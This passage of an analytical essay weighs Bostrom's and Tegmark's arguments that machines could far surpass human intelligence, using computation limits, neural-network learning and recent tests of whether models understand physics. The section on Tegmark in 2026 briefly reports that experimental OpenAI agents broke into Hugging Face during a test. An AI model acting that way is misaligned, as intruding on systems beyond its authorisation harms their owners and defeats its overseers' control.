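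Memory may matter more for understanding. People can keep only four or five chunks of information in mind at once. Bostrom suggests that a machine with a larger working memory might immediately see relationships that people have to work out slowly. He cites the psychologist Jacob Feldman, who found that how hard a category is to learn depends on the length of the shortest logical formula that defines it. People already find formulas with three or four terms very difficult. This fits the view of understanding as compression, because it suggests that people can take in only short descriptions directly. But people can also write a long formula down and study it one part at a time, so a machine with a larger working memory could have a great practical advantage without understanding anything that people never could.

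A larger working memory could also require a lot of computation. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* suggests that the mind may compare every item in working memory with every other, or even try the items in every possible order. Going from five items to nine would take about three times as much work in the first case and 3,000 times as much in the second.

Some of Bostrom's other comparisons are less clear-cut. He cites an estimate that an adult's long-term memory holds about a billion bits, much less than a cheap smartphone, but notes that the limit would be around a million times higher if each connection between neurons stored one bit. Brains were also far more energy-efficient. The fastest supercomputer of 2013 needed 17.6 million watts, while a brain runs on about 20.

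### Copying and editing minds

In an earlier piece for the online magazine Edge, Bostrom wrote that "qualitative" advantages may be even more important than processing power and memory. He pointed out that people can easily copy an artificial mind, and that each copy starts with everything its predecessors knew. A human scientist needs decades of education, and her students must start from the beginning.

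Bostrom adds several advantages of this kind. Researchers could edit a digital mind, for instance by adding neurons to one region of a simulated brain, and undo the change if it failed. A billion copies of one program could exchange memories every hour, so that each knew what any of them had learned. This would require a common format for memories, which the first brain emulations would lack because every brain stores knowledge in its own way. Copies could also share a single goal and so avoid many of the disputes that hold back human organisations.

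Shared memories would help with the unread papers that might hold back MegaEarth. But identical copies would probably share their mistakes too. A billion copies of one mind might contribute little more than one perspective, and Bostrom himself attributes part of a collective's strength to combining many perspectives.

Bostrom also expects machines to have new specialised abilities. Vision requires an enormous amount of calculation, but people see effortlessly because their brains have dedicated machinery for it. A machine could have equally specialised machinery for engineering or business strategy, for which people have to use general-purpose reasoning.

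Bostrom says his argument succeeds even if some of these advantages are illusory, so long as one of them is large enough. That is reasonable if the conclusion is only that machines could outperform people. It doesn't follow that machines could understand things people never could, because speed, storage and copying would all let them do more of what people already do. The stronger conclusion has to rest on abilities of a different kind.

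### Talents that nobody has

Bostrom has no mind above the human range to study, so he argues by comparison. His argument has three premises, the last of which he leaves implicit:

1. People have talents that other animals lack, such as complex language and long-term planning, and differences in speed or organisation do not fully explain this.
2. Some people lack one particular talent and are otherwise normal, so these talents depend on specialised brain circuits and not only on general processing power.
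3. Human brains are unlikely to contain every useful circuit of this kind.

Bostrom concludes that there may be possible talents that no human has, and that a machine with no more computing power than a brain could benefit enormously from having them.

To support the first premise, Bostrom says that elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than people, and that ants live in well-organised societies. Small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers nevertheless have highly developed human abilities. He concedes that such a band may have inherited its language and tools from a much larger population. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that people may simply be unusually good at accumulating knowledge from one another. If so, we may owe most of our lead over chimpanzees to a single talent, which would make it harder to infer that many others remain to be found.

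The second premise is more secure. People with congenital amusia cannot hum or recognise simple tunes, yet most of their other abilities are normal. The third premise is also plausible, because brain circuits for subjects like quantum mechanics would not have helped our ancestors survive or reproduce.

Even if all three premises are true, a mind that lacks a talent may still be able to grasp the same truths in another, harder way. A person with amusia can read a score, measure the frequency of each note, and work out that two pianists are playing the same tune. Bats interpret sonar better than people do, but people understand sonar well enough to build it. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* mentions Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", a part of the mind specialised for modelling computer code. A programmer with one might notice a bug as easily as the rest of us notice a crooked picture.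 Other programmers can find the same bug by proving formally what the code does, although this is usually too slow to be worth the effort.

Language seems to be different, because a chimpanzee without it cannot reach calculus by a longer route. Bostrom says that people would become superintelligent if they gained a new set of mental modules as valuable as those for language. To establish a gap in principle, he would have to show that at least one of the talents we lack is like language in this way, and his argument does not. Language may be exceptional because it lets people describe and teach things for which they have no special talent. The physicist David Deutsch holds that human thought is universal, which would rule out a gap in principle.

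Bostrom words the claim cautiously. He describes problems that are beyond lesser minds "for all practical purposes", and ideas too deep or complicated for present-day people "to discover or use effectively". People might still understand such an idea after a machine had found and explained it. He thinks the most likely examples are problems whose parts depend on one another in so many ways that nobody can solve them piece by piece and check each step, and he mentions some kinds of art, strategy and science.

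Bostrom also speculates that philosophy progresses slowly because human brains are unsuited to it, and compares the greatest philosophers to "dogs walking on their hind legs". A reader in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion offers two other explanations. Philosophers may need tools from fields such as statistics and linguistics that their training leaves out, or people may already have some of the answers and dislike them. Slow progress fits all three explanations, so it is weak evidence for Bostrom's.

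### Pencil and paper

Bostrom considers an objection to the idea of quality superintelligence in a note to the chapter. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols one at a time according to fixed rules. The Church–Turing thesis holds that it can carry out any computation. A person with unlimited paper and time can follow the same rules. If a machine's thinking is computation, such a person could therefore reproduce all of it, and a quality superintelligence would differ from us only in speed and memory.

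Bostrom replies that minds should be compared by what they can achieve with finite memory in a reasonable time. A computer might perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations in a second. A person doing one operation a second without sleeping would need about 32 million years to do the same. He adds that someone with an IQ of 85 could learn to follow the rules of a Turing machine but presumably could not have discovered general relativity. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* imagines giving a monkey an extremely fast computer. The monkey would want bananas but would not know how to program the computer to get them. Speed is useful only once somebody has found the right program, and finding it may require a better mind.

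A more precise reply in the same discussion is that making a mind faster shortens every task by the same factor, while a better method can shorten some tasks far more than others. For example, sorting a list of n items by comparing every item with every other takes about n<sup>2</sup> steps, while a better method takes about n log<sub>2</sub> n. The better method needs about 50,000 times fewer steps for a million items and about 33 million times fewer for a billion. No fixed increase in speed can make up for a worse method at every size of problem. Quality is therefore more than speed, although people could learn the better method once someone had found it.

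The objection also assumes that reproducing a computation amounts to understanding it. Like the man in Searle's Chinese room, a person who worked through a machine's program by hand could calculate every step of its reasoning about physics without learning any physics.

### Three meanings of "intelligence"

Other critics object to the way Bostrom uses the word "intelligence". In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay from 2018, a critic finds three different meanings in the book:

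- the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can perform
- a single measurable quantity, somewhat like IQ
- skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends

According to the critic, Bostrom needs a different meaning of "intelligence" at each stage of his argument. Designing AI is a cognitive task, so a machine that is intelligent in the first sense would be good at it. When Bostrom describes a machine whose intelligence grows in proportion to its current level, he treats intelligence as a single quantity. When he argues that an intelligent machine could have almost any goal, he relies on the third sense. The critic concludes that no single sense makes all of Bostrom's conclusions likely.

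The charge has some basis in the text. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, summarises Bostrom's formula for the growth of intelligence as "optimization power" (the skill and effort that go into improving a system) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard the system is to improve). The formula gives a single rate for intelligence as a whole. But Bostrom says in a note that he draws cognitive ability as one line only for simplicity, and that a profile of many abilities would serve just as well.

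A commenter on the critique makes a similar reply, that a machine could improve several abilities at once. A small model shows how this could work. Let a be a machine's skill at writing algorithms and b its skill at designing chips, and suppose that each skill helps to improve the other:

da/dt = kb and db/dt = ka

Adding the two equations gives d(a + b)/dt = k(a + b), so the total grows exponentially even though neither skill improves itself. Explosive growth therefore doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. But an ability that neither a nor b improves, such as an understanding of history, will not grow with them, so the critic is right that rapid growth in some abilities does not guarantee growth in all of them. Chalmers faced the same difficulty because his argument needed gains in the ability to design machines to bring gains in other abilities.

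Some human abilities might depend on human limitations. People can express only a small part of what they think, while computers exchange billions of bits a second. Social skill may have developed because people had to guess one another's thoughts from very little evidence. Machines that communicate freely might never need to develop it in the same way, and could remain worse at it than we are. But a machine could perhaps learn the skill from records of human behaviour without sharing that limitation. Bostrom's definition also requires superiority only in "virtually all" domains.

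Bostrom's idea of quality superintelligence is similarly ambiguous. He describes a mind as far above ours as ours is above a chimpanzee's, which treats minds as points on a scale, but his argument about missing talents treats intelligence as a collection of separate abilities. He doesn't need the scale if a machine matches people in every talent and has one more, because it would then be ahead of us however we weighed the talents. If it gained a new talent but lacked one of ours, whether it was ahead would depend on how much each talent counted.

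## Why does Tegmark hold that physics leaves room for far greater minds?

Bostrom argues from particular advantages that machines might have over brains. Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts further back. He asks what a lump of matter has to do in order to be intelligent, and how much more of it the laws of physics would allow. The argument of Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, has three premises:

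1. Intelligence is the "ability to accomplish complex goals", and a system gets it by remembering, computing and learning.
2. Memory, computation and learning are substrate-independent, meaning that they depend on the pattern of information processing and not on the material that carries it out.
3. Brains are far below the physical limits of computation.

He concludes that nothing known in physics caps intelligence at the human level.

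The definition in the first premise rules out a single scale like IQ. Tegmark sees no sensible way to say whether a program that plays only chess is more intelligent than one that plays only Go. A third program is more intelligent than both if it is at least as good as they are at every goal and better at one. By this rule, a machine that beat people at everything except comforting a child would not count as more intelligent than people.

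### How matter remembers

A material can store information if it has several states that last. Tegmark's example is a ball on a surface with sixteen valleys. The ball stays in whichever valley it rolls into, because lifting it out takes more energy than small jolts supply. Its position records a number from 1 to 16, which is four bits. A name engraved on a gold ring lasts for the same reason, while one traced on a pond vanishes within a second.

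The same bits can also move between materials. When someone emails a document to a friend who prints it, the text exists in turn as magnetised spots on a disk, electric charges, radio waves, laser pulses and ink, with no change in wording. Tegmark estimates that the connections between a brain's neurons hold about 100 terabytes, or 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, which is close to the higher of Bostrom's two figures. In 2016, a computer memory of that size cost a few thousand dollars.

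### How simple gates build any computation

A computation turns one state of memory into another according to a rule. A very simple one uses two switches connected in a row with a battery and an electromagnet, and a third switch that the magnet can pull open. Current reaches the magnet only when the first two switches are both closed. If a closed switch stands for 1 and an open switch for 0, the third switch shows 0 when the first two are both 1, and 1 otherwise. Engineers call this a NAND gate, short for "not and". On a chip, a pair of transistors does the same job.

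Five NAND gates can add two binary digits, A and B. The first gate computes N = A NAND B. Three more compute the sum, (A NAND N) NAND (B NAND N). The fifth takes N as both inputs and inverts it to give the carry digit.

| A | B | N | Carry | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows that one plus one is 10, which is two in binary. Chains of such adders can add longer numbers, and more gates can multiply them. Tegmark explains that NAND gates are universal, meaning that enough of them can compute anything that any computer can. Networks of simple artificial neurons are universal too, and so is Turing's machine with its strip of tape.

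NAND gates suffice for inputs of a fixed length because one can write a table of every possible input and its correct answer, build a group of gates that recognises each input whose answer is 1, and join the groups together. But a table for n bits has 2<sup>n</sup> rows, so this method can require impractically many gates. The result would also be a lookup table, like the one for chess endgames. Universality therefore guarantees that some arrangement of matter gives the right answers, but not that a practical one exists or that the arrangement involves any understanding.

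### How a network learns

People arranged the gates in a pocket calculator, but matter that learns has to rearrange itself. Tegmark imagines someone repeatedly placing a ball at the position 3.14159 on a flat surface of soft clay, gradually pressing a valley into it. Afterwards, anyone who remembers only that π is about 3 can put the ball at 3, and it will roll to the more exact value. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield showed how a network of neurons could store memories in a similar way. Such a network can hold about 138 memories per thousand neurons before it starts to confuse them badly.

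Modern networks use a different rule. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, and applies a simple function to the total. Training changes each weight in whichever direction reduces the error. Suppose a single neuron multiplies its input by a weight w and should output 6 when the input is 2. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is −16, so increasing w reduces the error. Increasing w by 0.05 times the size of the slope brings it to 1.8 and the output to 3.6. The next step brings the output to 4.56, and w eventually settles at 3. Training a large network adjusts millions of weights at once in this way.

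The clay only stores what someone pressed into it, but a useful network has to handle new cases. It is not obvious why small networks can do this. A black-and-white picture with a million pixels, each in one of 256 shades, has 256<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible forms, a number with about 2.4 million digits. A table giving the chance that each picture shows a cat would not fit in the universe, yet networks with only thousands or millions of weights sort such pictures well.

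Tegmark and his student Henry Lin argue that part of the answer lies in physics. Because the laws of nature are simple, the functions that people care about are a tiny and unusually orderly fraction of all possible functions, and neural networks happen to be good at largely the same ones. With another student, David Rolnick, they also showed that depth helps. Multiplying n numbers takes about 2<sup>n</sup> neurons in a network with one layer but only about 4n in a deep one, so multiplying twenty numbers takes about a million neurons in the first and eighty in the second. This result supports the claim about understanding more strongly than universality does, because a network much smaller than the table has to exploit regularities in its subject. Compression theorists require this of understanding, although the regularities might be superficial.

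### Why the material might not matter

In his short essay *Substrate-Independence* (2017), Tegmark compares computation with waves. Physicists can work out how sound bends through a doorway without knowing what air is made of, because the only property of the air in the wave equation is the wave's speed. They used that equation long before anyone established that atoms exist. Sound still needs some gas, but most details of the gas make no difference. A program likewise needs a computer, and it gives the same results on any universal computer with enough time and memory.

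This shows that computation is substrate-independent. It shows the same about intelligence only if intelligence is a matter of computation, which Tegmark presents as the conventional wisdom among AI researchers. Critics such as Searle point out that a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. But a simulated calculator really does add. If intelligence is the ability to accomplish goals, as Tegmark defines it, then it is like addition in this respect, since a move that wins a chess game wins it regardless of what chose the move. His second premise therefore depends heavily on his definition, and someone who thinks intelligence requires more than success can accept all his physics and still reject that premise.

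The material does affect speed, cost and energy use, which is why Bostrom's comparison of brains with computer hardware still matters.

### Lloyd's limit for a kilogram of matter

For his third premise Tegmark draws on a colleague at MIT. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated how much computing one kilogram of matter could do in a volume of one litre. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system to change into a clearly different state, as when a bit flips from 0 to 1. For a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest state, the minimum is

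Δt = πħ/2E

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10<sup>−34</sup> joule seconds. The system can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. By Einstein's formula E = mc<sup>2</sup>, a kilogram contains about 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, which gives a limit of 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second. Dividing the energy among more gates doesn't raise the total, because each gate then runs proportionately slower. Lloyd estimates the memory from the number of distinct states the matter could be in, and arrives at about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits.

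Tegmark puts this limit at 10<sup>33</sup> times the power of 2017 computers. That figure is consistent with the hardware of the time. Dividing Lloyd's speed by 10<sup>33</sup> leaves about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> elementary operations a second for each kilogram. Tegmark counts about 100,000 of these for each floating-point operation, the standard measure of computing work. The result is about 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> floating-point operations a second, roughly what a good graphics card could do in 2017. If computers doubled in power every two years, they would reach the limit after 110 doublings, or about 220 years.

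To reach the limit, a one-kilogram computer would have to turn all its matter into energy, and Lloyd likens the state of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Removing its errors would take about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. He also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus, which could perform about 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second. This figure better shows how much room remains, and it is still about 10<sup>22</sup> times the speed of computers in 2017.

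Tegmark's 33 orders of magnitude compare the limit with computers, but his premise is about brains. According to *Life 3.0* (2018), a reader's notes on the book, he estimates that simulating a brain takes about 10<sup>17</sup> floating-point operations a second, close to the speed of the best supercomputer of 2015. Axios' *Life's third act* (2017) reports him as saying that hardware with the brain's power cost about $1,000. No supercomputer cost $1,000, so the two estimates probably measure different things, perhaps the cost of copying what every neuron does and the cost of doing equally good work. The premise holds on either estimate, because even the higher one amounts to 10<sup>22</sup> elementary operations a second, and Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter could do 10<sup>18</sup> times as many.

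But a machine that does 10<sup>33</sup> times as many operations may be far less than 10<sup>33</sup> times better at its task. Suppose a planner can find the best combination of yes-or-no decisions only by trying every combination. Each extra decision doubles the work, so a computer 10<sup>33</sup> times faster could handle only 110 more decisions. If the planner had a method whose work grew with the square of the number of decisions, the same computer could handle a problem 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> times larger. As with Bostrom's fast minds, the gain depends heavily on the method, which Lloyd's calculation does not cover.

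### Three stages of life and a rising sea

Tegmark fits the argument into a history of life in three stages. He defines life broadly, as a process that can keep its complexity and replicate. In *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, an extract from the book in Scientific American, he explains that a narrower definition, such as one requiring cells, might exclude intelligent machines from the start.

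In Life 1.0, which includes bacteria, evolution supplies both the hardware (the body) and the software (the rules for processing information). In Life 2.0, evolution still supplies the body, but the organism can learn much of its software. In the interview Ask Biologist's *Life 3.0*, Tegmark, who grew up speaking Swedish, describes learning English as installing a module in his brain. Human DNA stores about 1.6 gigabytes, roughly 1/60,000 of his estimate for the brain's connections, so genes cannot specify everything an adult knows. Life 3.0 would design its own hardware as well as its software. It doesn't exist yet, though he suggests that pacemakers and cochlear implants may make people Life 2.1.

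As the stages show, a physicist can learn a new theory but can't double the number of neurons in her brain. A machine could in principle add processors, although it would still need a design that used them well.

Tegmark illustrates progress so far with a metaphor from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In the "landscape of human competence", height represents how hard a task is for computers, and the sea covers whatever they can already do. Arithmetic and rote memorisation lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Moravec expected the water to cover the peaks within another half century. People judge difficulty differently. Multiplying 314,159 by 271,828 feels much harder to them than recognising a friend in a photograph, because more than a quarter of the brain is machinery dedicated to seeing and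 moving.

Many separate programs covered the lowlands, so the picture of a single sea can mislead by suggesting that a single ability is rising. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have beaten a four-year-old at noughts and crosses.

Tegmark adds a critical water level, at which machines can design AI and Good's intelligence explosion could begin. He calls this the threshold for "universal intelligence" and claims that a system above it could, with enough time and resources, make itself as good at any goal as any other intelligent being. He compares such systems to Turing's universal computers, but he has no proof like Turing's. His claim, like Chalmers's argument, also faces the difficulty that skill at designing AI may not bring skill at subjects such as history.

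### From physically possible to built

Impett, in *Prometheus Wired*, reads Tegmark's tour of memory devices and logic gates as an attempt to reassure readers who doubt that machines could rank above living things. The tour is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence requires living tissue. It is much less useful to an engineer who wants to know what to build, because physics permits things that nobody knows how to make, such as a spacecraft that travels at nine-tenths of the speed of light.

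Lloyd warns that designers may never reach his limits, however ingenious they become, and he calls Moore's law a law "of human ingenuity, not of nature". Even reading out a large memory could be a serious problem. A computer with 10<sup>23</sup> bits would take thousands of years to output them one at a time at 10<sup>12</sup> bits a second.

Tegmark points out that the cost of computation has halved roughly every two years for more than a century, falling by a factor of about 10<sup>18</sup>. It kept falling as engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. Each generation of technology helps to build the next. This is a good reason to expect further progress, but Thorstad's figures on chip research show that keeping up the pace has taken ever more researchers and money.

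Brains show that matter can reach human intelligence without getting close to Lloyd's limits, but they are no evidence that anyone can build a mind far above ours. Tegmark says that people must stay open to the possibility that machines will never surpass them at all cognitive tasks. He concludes only that physics gives no reason to rule out machines that do.

### Success without understanding

Tegmark says that his definition covers understanding, because understanding something is one of the complex goals a system might have. So a system can be very good at other goals without understanding anything. In 2014 a team at Google built a network that captioned a photograph "A group of young people playing a game of frisbee", and Tegmark remarks that it had no understanding of people, games or frisbees. He says something similar about the translation systems of the time.

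A program from the AI company DeepMind learned to play the video game Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The program received only the score and a list of numbers describing the screen, and nobody gave it the concept of a ball. At first it missed nearly every shot. Later it learned to drill a hole through one side of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind it and scored very quickly, a trick its programmers had not known. The same method learned 49 Atari games and beat human testers at 29 of them.

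The trick works because a ball trapped behind the wall keeps hitting bricks. The programmers understood this once they had seen it. The program may not have understood it, since training it to raise its score could have produced the strategy without any grasp of why it worked. To find out, one would have to alter the game and see whether the program adapted. Tegmark's definition counts the program as intelligent, in a very narrow way, even without that test.

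In his essay, Tegmark separates the question of how intelligence works from the question of why there is any experience at all, which Chalmers calls the hard problem. Tegmark believes that consciousness is the way information feels when a system processes it in certain complex ways, though he admits that nobody yet knows which ways. If he is right, consciousness would also be substrate-independent. His argument about intelligence does not depend on this view.

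### Tegmark's premises and Bostrom's

| | Tegmark | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of intelligence | Ability to accomplish complex goals | For superintelligence, performance far above the human level in virtually all domains of interest |
| Source of the machine's advantage | Any suitable matter can compute, and brains are far below the physical limits | Faster parts, more room to grow, copying and editing, and perhaps talents that no human has |
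| Assumption about goals | Intelligence is neutral between good and bad goals, which may be the machine's own or a user's | Almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal |
| Left open | Whether engineers will get there, and whether success brings understanding | When it will happen, and whether a machine could grasp what people never could |

The main difference between the two arguments is that Bostrom's assumes more. Tegmark's physics is secure, but it supports only the claim that far greater minds are possible. Bostrom explains how a designer might produce one, but each of his mechanisms is open to challenge. An engineer who could copy and edit a working digital mind could use some of the additional computing power that Lloyd's calculation allows. Neither argument shows that people could never understand what such a mind discovered, since a machine with 10<sup>18</sup>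 times a brain's computing power might still find theories that fit on a page.

### Tegmark in 2026

By 2026 Tegmark was much more definite about timing. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its experimental agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, he said in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* that AI systems now have goals of their own and can pursue them in the world. He called the incident a "canary in the coal mine". The break-in is evidence that systems can pursue complicated goals without supervision, which is part of what he means by intelligence, but it offers little evidence about whether they understand the world better than people do.

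In September, Tegmark said in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* that the idea of superintelligence was old, but that it was new that "we're getting so close to being outsmarted." He didn't say when that would happen. His example of superintelligence was a cluster of AIs that together were smarter than all eight billion people, which is much harder to achieve than an AI smarter than any one person. He also has a public position to defend, since he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which is campaigning to stop the development of such systems.

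Lloyd's limit was the same in 1950 as it is now, so any argument that the gap is small has to rest on what recent systems can do. Other researchers CBS News interviewed disagree with Tegmark about those systems. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that current systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects that matching the full range of human skills will take years, if not decades.

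## Do present systems grasp the world, and is there one scale on which to rank them?

The arguments so far concern machines that people might one day build. Critics of present systems usually raise one of two objections. Some say that these systems predict well without understanding what they predict. Others say that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so calling a machine "more intelligent than people" has no clear meaning.

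### A model that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested the first objection on the case of Kepler and Newton in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict the positions of planets. It learned from ten million simulated sequences, each recording a star and up to ten planets at regular intervals. The model was small by current standards, with 109 million weights, but it predicted very well. On solar systems it had never seen, its squared error in predicting the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating each planet's last position.

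Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravitation, by which the force between two bodies is proportional to m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub>/r<sup>2</sup>, where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are their masses and r is the distance between them. They reasoned that how a scientist generalises from a few observations reveals her theory. So they fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) to predict the force on each planet. For our solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly.

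The researchers repeated the test of the force's strength across 10,000 simulated solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best matched the model's answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's law. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

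In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues gave three general-purpose models (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying that the values measured force. Most of the models' guesses at the remaining values were poor. The test used only five solar systems, and newer models have replaced all three.

The main experiment shows that a system can predict almost perfectly without understanding the subject in a way that carries over to a related task. But the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse that Kepler's laws were enough to predict. Training did not reward the model for learning anything beyond those laws, and a model that had learned exactly what Kepler knew might have failed the same test.

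### Two later explanations of the failure

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the model's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own arbitrary symbol, so the model had to learn which intervals were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, so it lacked the precise distances needed to work out a force.

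Liu and colleagues gave their own models the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added small random errors during training so that the models learned to recover from mistakes. They fitted linear formulas to the models' internal activity to see which physical quantities they could read from it. A model given the last 100 positions held almost exact values for the dimensions of the ellipse, as if it were using Kepler's laws, while a model given only the last two held almost exact values for the force. Two positions are enough to apply Newton's laws because they give the planet's position and velocity, which determine how it moves next.

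The model with the longer context made better predictions, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured Kepler's method over Newton's. Liu and colleagues got the deeper theory only by restricting the model's input, and they chose the right restriction because they already knew the theory. They also had to know to look for force.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the test is at fault. They repeated the orbit experiment but read the force from the trained model's internal activity without changing the model. Their readings correlated at 0.91 with the true forces, even for solar systems outside the range of the training data. After fine-tuning, the model's answers correlated at only 0.05. Fine-tuning had weakened the model's record of speed and distance, which Internò and colleagues blame on narrow data in which every star had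 the same mass.

This makes the original result less damaging but doesn't reverse it. The readings were still off by about 24% on average, and the formula behind them contained an unexplained term besides the correct 1/r<sup>2</sup>. Vafa and colleagues had already warned that many quantities may be recoverable from a network's activity, and that recovering one does not prove that the network uses it. A model may contain the information for Newton's law and still not apply it to a new problem.

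### Finding laws in invented worlds

A more direct test is to put a system in a world with unfamiliar physics and ask it for the laws. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) presents 22 such worlds, with features like invisible particles, extra dimensions and forces that change over time. The system chose where to place test particles, watched how they moved, then submitted a written explanation and a program that predicted new trajectories. To pass, it needed accurate predictions and a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 for its explanation, which another AI model marked against an expert's guide.

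Claude Opus 4.7 passed about 26% of the worlds on a single attempt, and half at least once in five attempts. In the worlds it passed, it explained the law and predicted new cases, which is most of what the working definition of understanding requires. It could not have recalled the answers from a textbook, because no textbook describes those worlds.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but its average explanation score was slightly lower, 0.59 against 0.61, a difference within the margin of error. Its results with more rounds of experiments are better evidence that prediction can improve without explanation. Its predictions kept improving, but its explanations did not improve significantly after the fourth round. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that it settled on a law early and then adjusted the numbers.

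*NewtPhys* (Cavada, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models on physics in images. The models did reasonably well on common-sense questions about a scene but struggled with Newtonian mechanics. All but two were open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems.

### Chollet, Kelly and LeCun on general intelligence

The second objection would apply even to a machine that understood everything it predicted. In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, Chollet argued that intelligence is always tied to a situation. A brain works as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He doubted that a human brain could keep an octopus's body alive, because human brains come with reflexes and expectations suited to human bodies. A child who grows up without human company doesn't develop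 normal human abilities, however good her brain is. Chollet added that most of our intelligence lies outside our brains, in books, tools and institutions.

This is a good argument against a machine that becomes superintelligent by thinking in isolation. It is weaker against systems with access to libraries, computers and laboratories, since people can improve a machine's situation as well as its program. It is also a reason to compare machines with people who have their usual tools and colleagues, as both of Bostrom's baselines do to some extent.

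In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued against ranking minds on a single scale because intelligence combines many abilities that vary independently. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do, yet nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people. Kelly also argued that engineering always involves trade-offs, so no mind can be the best at everything and "smarter than humans" is meaningless. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts part of this argument. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports his view that no single scale allows a direct comparison of machine and human intelligence.

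Trade-offs limit what a designer can do with fixed resources. A designer with far more resources can improve on an older design in every respect at once, as a modern phone improves on a pocket calculator, a paper map and a cassette player. Machines can have far more memory, energy and computing power than a brain, so trade-offs alone don't guarantee that people will remain better than machines at something.

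In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said that general intelligence does not exist and that human intelligence is highly specialised. He argued that people are good at moving around and dealing with one another because they evolved to do so, and that they are poor at chess compared with computers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He wrote that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He pointed out that people with brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, science and airliners.

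LeCun answered by calculating that a brain can implement only a tiny share of the possible ways to assign "yes" or "no" to its visual inputs. If each of the million or so fibres of the optic nerve carries a 0 or a 1, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible inputs, and the number of ways to assign "yes" or "no" to every input is 2 raised to that number. If each of the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> connections stores 32 bits, a brain can implement at most 2 raised to the power of 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> of these assignments.

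The calculation is correct, but nearly all the assignments that a brain misses are random lists with no pattern. People do not care about such functions, as Tegmark and Lin argued about pictures of cats. LeCun said that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. The remaining point is the one about efficiency that Bostrom made in reply to the pencil-and-paper objection. It gives no reason to think that machines cannot overtake people, because if human intelligence is specialised, a machine's could be less so.

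### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

Chollet cited the no-free-lunch theorem, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in 1996, against general intelligence. Hassabis appealed to it too. A small case shows why no way of learning beats the rest across all possible worlds. Suppose four boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and a learner opens three before guessing the fourth. There are 16 ways to fill the boxes. Whatever the first three contain, exactly two of the 16 remain possible, one with a 0 in the last box and one with a 1. If all 16 are equally likely, every method of guessing is right half the time, so a learner who has found three 1s has no more reason to guess 1 than 0.

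The theorem implies that every learner needs some bias, meaning a tendency to expect certain patterns before the evidence settles the matter, and that no bias suits every possible world. But the actual world is much more orderly than a random one, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied to Chollet, and the theorem doesn't imply that all learners do equally well in it. The theorem also doesn't rule out a machine whose biases fit the actual world better than ours do.

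### Legg and Hutter's formula

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known single scale. They define the intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

The symbols have the following meanings:

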